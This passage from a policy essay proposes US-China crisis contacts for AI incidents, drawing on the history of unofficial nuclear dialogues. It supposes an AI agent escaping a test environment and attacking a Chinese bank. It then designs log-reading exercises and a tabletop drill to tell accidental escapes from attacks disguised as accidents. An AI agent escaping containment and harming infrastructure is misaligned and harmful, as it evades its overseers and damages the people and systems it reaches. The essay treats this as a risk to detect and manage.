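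By contrast, Carstarphen and Shapiro found no significant link between a project's length and its success, although successful projects tended to include more hours of dialogue. Both findings make sense if participants need time together but don't always use it well.

Some turnover is unavoidable. If a quarter of a 12-person team leaves each year, only about four original members remain after four years (12 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 3.8), just when they would have come to know their counterparts well. Roberts says bringing new people up to speed was one reason the nuclear dialogue lost momentum. But a group that never changes ages, and its members lose touch with current work. Overlapping terms would help, with each newcomer attending for some months alongside the person who is leaving.

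### Official, mixed or private

The mixed nuclear dialogue usually went ahead even when relations were tense. Official talks were more easily disrupted. The two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues in April 2008, but China put off the next one after an American arms sale to Taiwan. A private dialogue between arms control scientists, which began in 1988, was still going in 2020.

Unofficial talks can also become an excuse for avoiding official ones. The Americans hoped that the nuclear dialogue would lead to talks between governments. The Chinese refused official talks for years, then began to argue that they were unnecessary because the mixed ones were working so well. The Pentagon agency that paid for the dialogue finally withdrew. In AI, official talks already exist, but they began as part of the two countries' trade talks. If they remain part of them, a quarrel over tariffs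 could stop them.

The nuclear experts kept their discussions private but announced the meetings and published summaries. This seems a sensible compromise, because complete secrecy can backfire, as it may have in the 1967 contact with Hanoi.

Large conferences help people meet but are poorly suited to solving problems. The Beijing half of the nuclear dialogue grew from 29 participants to more than 80, which brought in most of the relevant Chinese agencies. But Santoro and Gromoll found that the Chinese spoke more freely in small groups and in tabletop exercises, in which participants respond to an invented crisis. Santoro (2022) adds in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the two sides mostly explained their positions and rarely tried to solve problems outside such exercises.

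Whether to include other countries depends on the task. Sun Chenghao wants Britain, France and Russia to join the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, and Cai Cuihong wants developing countries to have a say in AI governance. These are good reasons to discuss principles with many countries. A telephone line is easier to run between two governments than among many, though an escaped AI agent may well pass through servers in a third country.

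### Place, money and language

Meeting in Beijing gave the nuclear experts access to senior Chinese officials. Meetings in Hawaii were less formal, and both delegations arrived jet-lagged. The delegations there were not always equal in size. In June 2012, eight Chinese participants met 25 Americans, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *7th Annual U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue*. Later, American visas became harder to get, and some Chinese participants complained of harassment at American airports. Meeting in a third country such as Singapore would avoid the visa problem, but Chinese participants would still need China's permission to travel.

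The Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the dialogue over 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. That was cheap, but relying mainly on one funder made the dialogue easy to end. Inclusive Peace (2023) found that sporadic funding made it harder for unofficial talks on the wars in Yemen and Syria to influence official ones. Contacts would be less vulnerable if several funders committed money years ahead.

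Interpreters need to be permanent members of the group. Unlike someone hired for a single night, an interpreter who has heard engineers argue about what "loss of control" means will know to ask which meaning they intend.

### Where the proposals of 2026 disagree

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between technical experts, with senior officials attending but no bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and the other could copy what it liked. They reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. They also thought the industry analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious. Two months later the governments agreed on the incident channel. It had no red lines, but a mechanism proved easier to announce than MacCarthy and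 Schonander had expected.

MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines, such as those Sun wants for AI in nuclear command, until the exchanges have built some trust. Their order seems better for the attack on the bank, because Beijing could not tell from a red line against such attacks whether anyone had crossed it on purpose.

The proposals differ on why the 2024 talks in Geneva produced no results. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical specialists and Chinese diplomats, while Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked technical capacity and authority. The two governments could fix a mismatch by choosing better delegations. If Asia Society is right, each also has to decide which of its agencies is in charge of advanced AI, which could take years.

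Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, recommends a working group on one or two subjects. Kimmel asked seven former officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial AI talks to rate 12 possible subjects. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software had a better than even chance of productive talks. The people involved in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every subject. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats scored well when Kimmel combined feasibility with importance. The respondents came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, so the poll mainly shows that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less from it.

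Kimmel would also ask companies and scientists for public comments before the talks. This would take little effort and could give officials knowledge they lack, but it would not create a contact who can be reached at any hour in a crisis.

### A working group on escaped agents

A group preparing for cases like the bank would need to discuss different subjects from those at the top of Kimmel's list. People who had spent three years discussing pathogens would know each other, but they wouldn't know how to recognize an escaped agent. Asia Society expects talks on loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario. However, according to China Daily, Sheehan suggested at the Brookings panel in October that technical exchanges could cover how to build test environments that really contain a model.

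In the design that follows, the numbers are suggestions. Each country names 12 people:

- four company engineers who run AI agents
- four model testers from government or research institutes
- two members of the national team that responds to computer emergencies
- one official from the office that staffs the incident channel
- one former official with access to the leadership, who chairs the team

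The teams' shared task is to read each other's logs. Four times a year, each team runs an agent, built on an older model that anyone can download, in a simulated network with no outside connection. In some runs the agent escapes from a test by itself, and in others a person directs it and tries to make the attack look like an accident. The team removes the labels and sends the logs to the other country, where the team there has one day to say how the agent got in, whether it is still active and whether a person directed it.

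The results would show how well the teams can use logs to tell accidents from disguised attacks. Suppose they answer "accident" for 80 percent of the real accidents and 40 percent of the disguised attacks. That answer is then twice as likely after a real accident as after a disguised attack. In the earlier calculation, a ratio of 2 is just enough to make Beijing hold back if it began with even odds. If the teams do no better than guessing, both governments should learn this before an emergency.

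The group meets in person twice a year, once in Singapore and once alternately in China or the United States, and talks by video every month. After each round, both chairs send the same two-page report to both governments, so that neither hears only its own side's version. The teams then brief their own officials. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes a precedent from July 2025, when an American delegation briefed the embassy in Beijing and two State Department offices after unofficial talks. In China, the report should also go to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Asia Society expects the regulator's warnings to reach the top leadership quickly, whereas the foreign ministry lacks the technical staff to assess them.

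The contact list names posts as well as people, with three engineers on call in each country. Someone calls one of them every month at an unannounced hour, and anyone who misses two calls comes off the list. Members who leave introduce their successors on a joint call. Each message carries a digital signature, because AI can imitate a familiar voice. If each engineer has a 70 percent chance of answering at night, at least one of the three will answer 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³). This assumes that they miss calls for unrelated reasons, and the list would fail if all three were ordered to stay silent.

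The written terms should therefore say what happens if either government suspends official talks. Visits and log exchanges would stop, but the monthly test calls and any conversation about a live incident would continue for six months. Universities in both countries would act as hosts, with three years of funding already secured, and an institute in Singapore would keep a copy of the procedures. If either government still forbids all contact, it should send a standard notice that the line is closed for political reasons. Silence would then be less alarming, because Beijing would expect it whether Washington's intentions were benign or hostile.

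### Rehearsing the bad night

Once a year the group runs a tabletop exercise. Each team stays in its own capital and uses the real contact list, so the exercise also tests the telephones. Chinese experts asked for more exercises of this kind when Roberts and colleagues reviewed the nuclear dialogue in 2020. An exercise based on the bank might run as follows.

| Hours after the start | What the teams learn | What the exercise tests |
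|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beijing sees card payments fail and traces the attack to American servers | Whether Beijing can ask for help without making an accusation |
| 1 | Washington receives the question, but no company has reported an escape | Whether Washington can say "we do not know yet" and keep looking |
| 3 | A company finds that an agent is missing, and its lawyers object to sharing the logs | Who can overrule the lawyers, and how fast |
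| 5 | Washington says the agent has stopped, but one Chinese bank is still under attack | Whether Beijing checks for a second copy before it assumes a lie |
| 7 | A minister in Beijing wants to cut off all contact | Whether the engineers may finish their work |

The organisers should toss a coin to decide whether the attack is an accident, and tell only the American team the result. If every exercise ended with an innocent explanation, the Chinese team would learn to expect one, and a real attacker could exploit that expectation. American officials may refuse to play a government that lies, so outside experts may have to take that role.

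Afterwards the teams compare how long each answer took and how recipients understood each message. One exercise a year is too few to show that misunderstandings are becoming rarer. By the usual statistical standards, showing that errors had fallen from one in five to one in ten would take about 200 messages before the training and another 200 after it. Staff could collect that many by interpreting short written messages between meetings.

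Organisers like exercises, although nobody seems to have tested whether governments handle a later crisis better when their experts have taken part in one. Exercises are still the easiest way to discover that a phone number is wrong or that nobody has the authority to release a log.

### Costs and the main objection

Two meetings a year would cost about $460,000 at the nuclear dialogue's prices. With the simulated networks, the exercise and a small staff, a reasonable guess for the total is $1 million to $2 million a year. The engineers' time may be harder to get than the money, because their employers are racing to release new models. Participants would also run personal risks; both sides in the nuclear dialogue worried that taking part might hurt their careers.

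Critics object that such contacts give a rival information and influence. On information, Santoro and Gromoll concede that the Americans told the Chinese more than they heard in return. But they reply that most of what the Americans said was already public, while the Chinese have few public documents, so even a little information from them was valuable. Both men took part in the dialogue, which makes them sympathetic judges. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, making a similar case for AI talks, which she said would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have a good reason not to send engineers to such talks.

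The danger of influence is more serious. For years Chinese participants assured the Americans that Beijing would not seek nuclear parity. By 2021 satellite pictures showed more than 100 new missile silos in China's western desert. The participants may have been sincere, but Americans who trusted them had reason to worry less than they should have. Kimmel adds that a government can use long talks to look responsible while changing nothing.

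The working group would reduce this risk by asking engineers to interpret evidence, not to vouch for their leaders' plans. Using old models and invented networks would also limit what each side reveals, though a team could still use what it learned to disguise a real attack better. Each government would have to decide whether having someone to call in a crisis was worth that risk, and could review the decision every year in light of the results.
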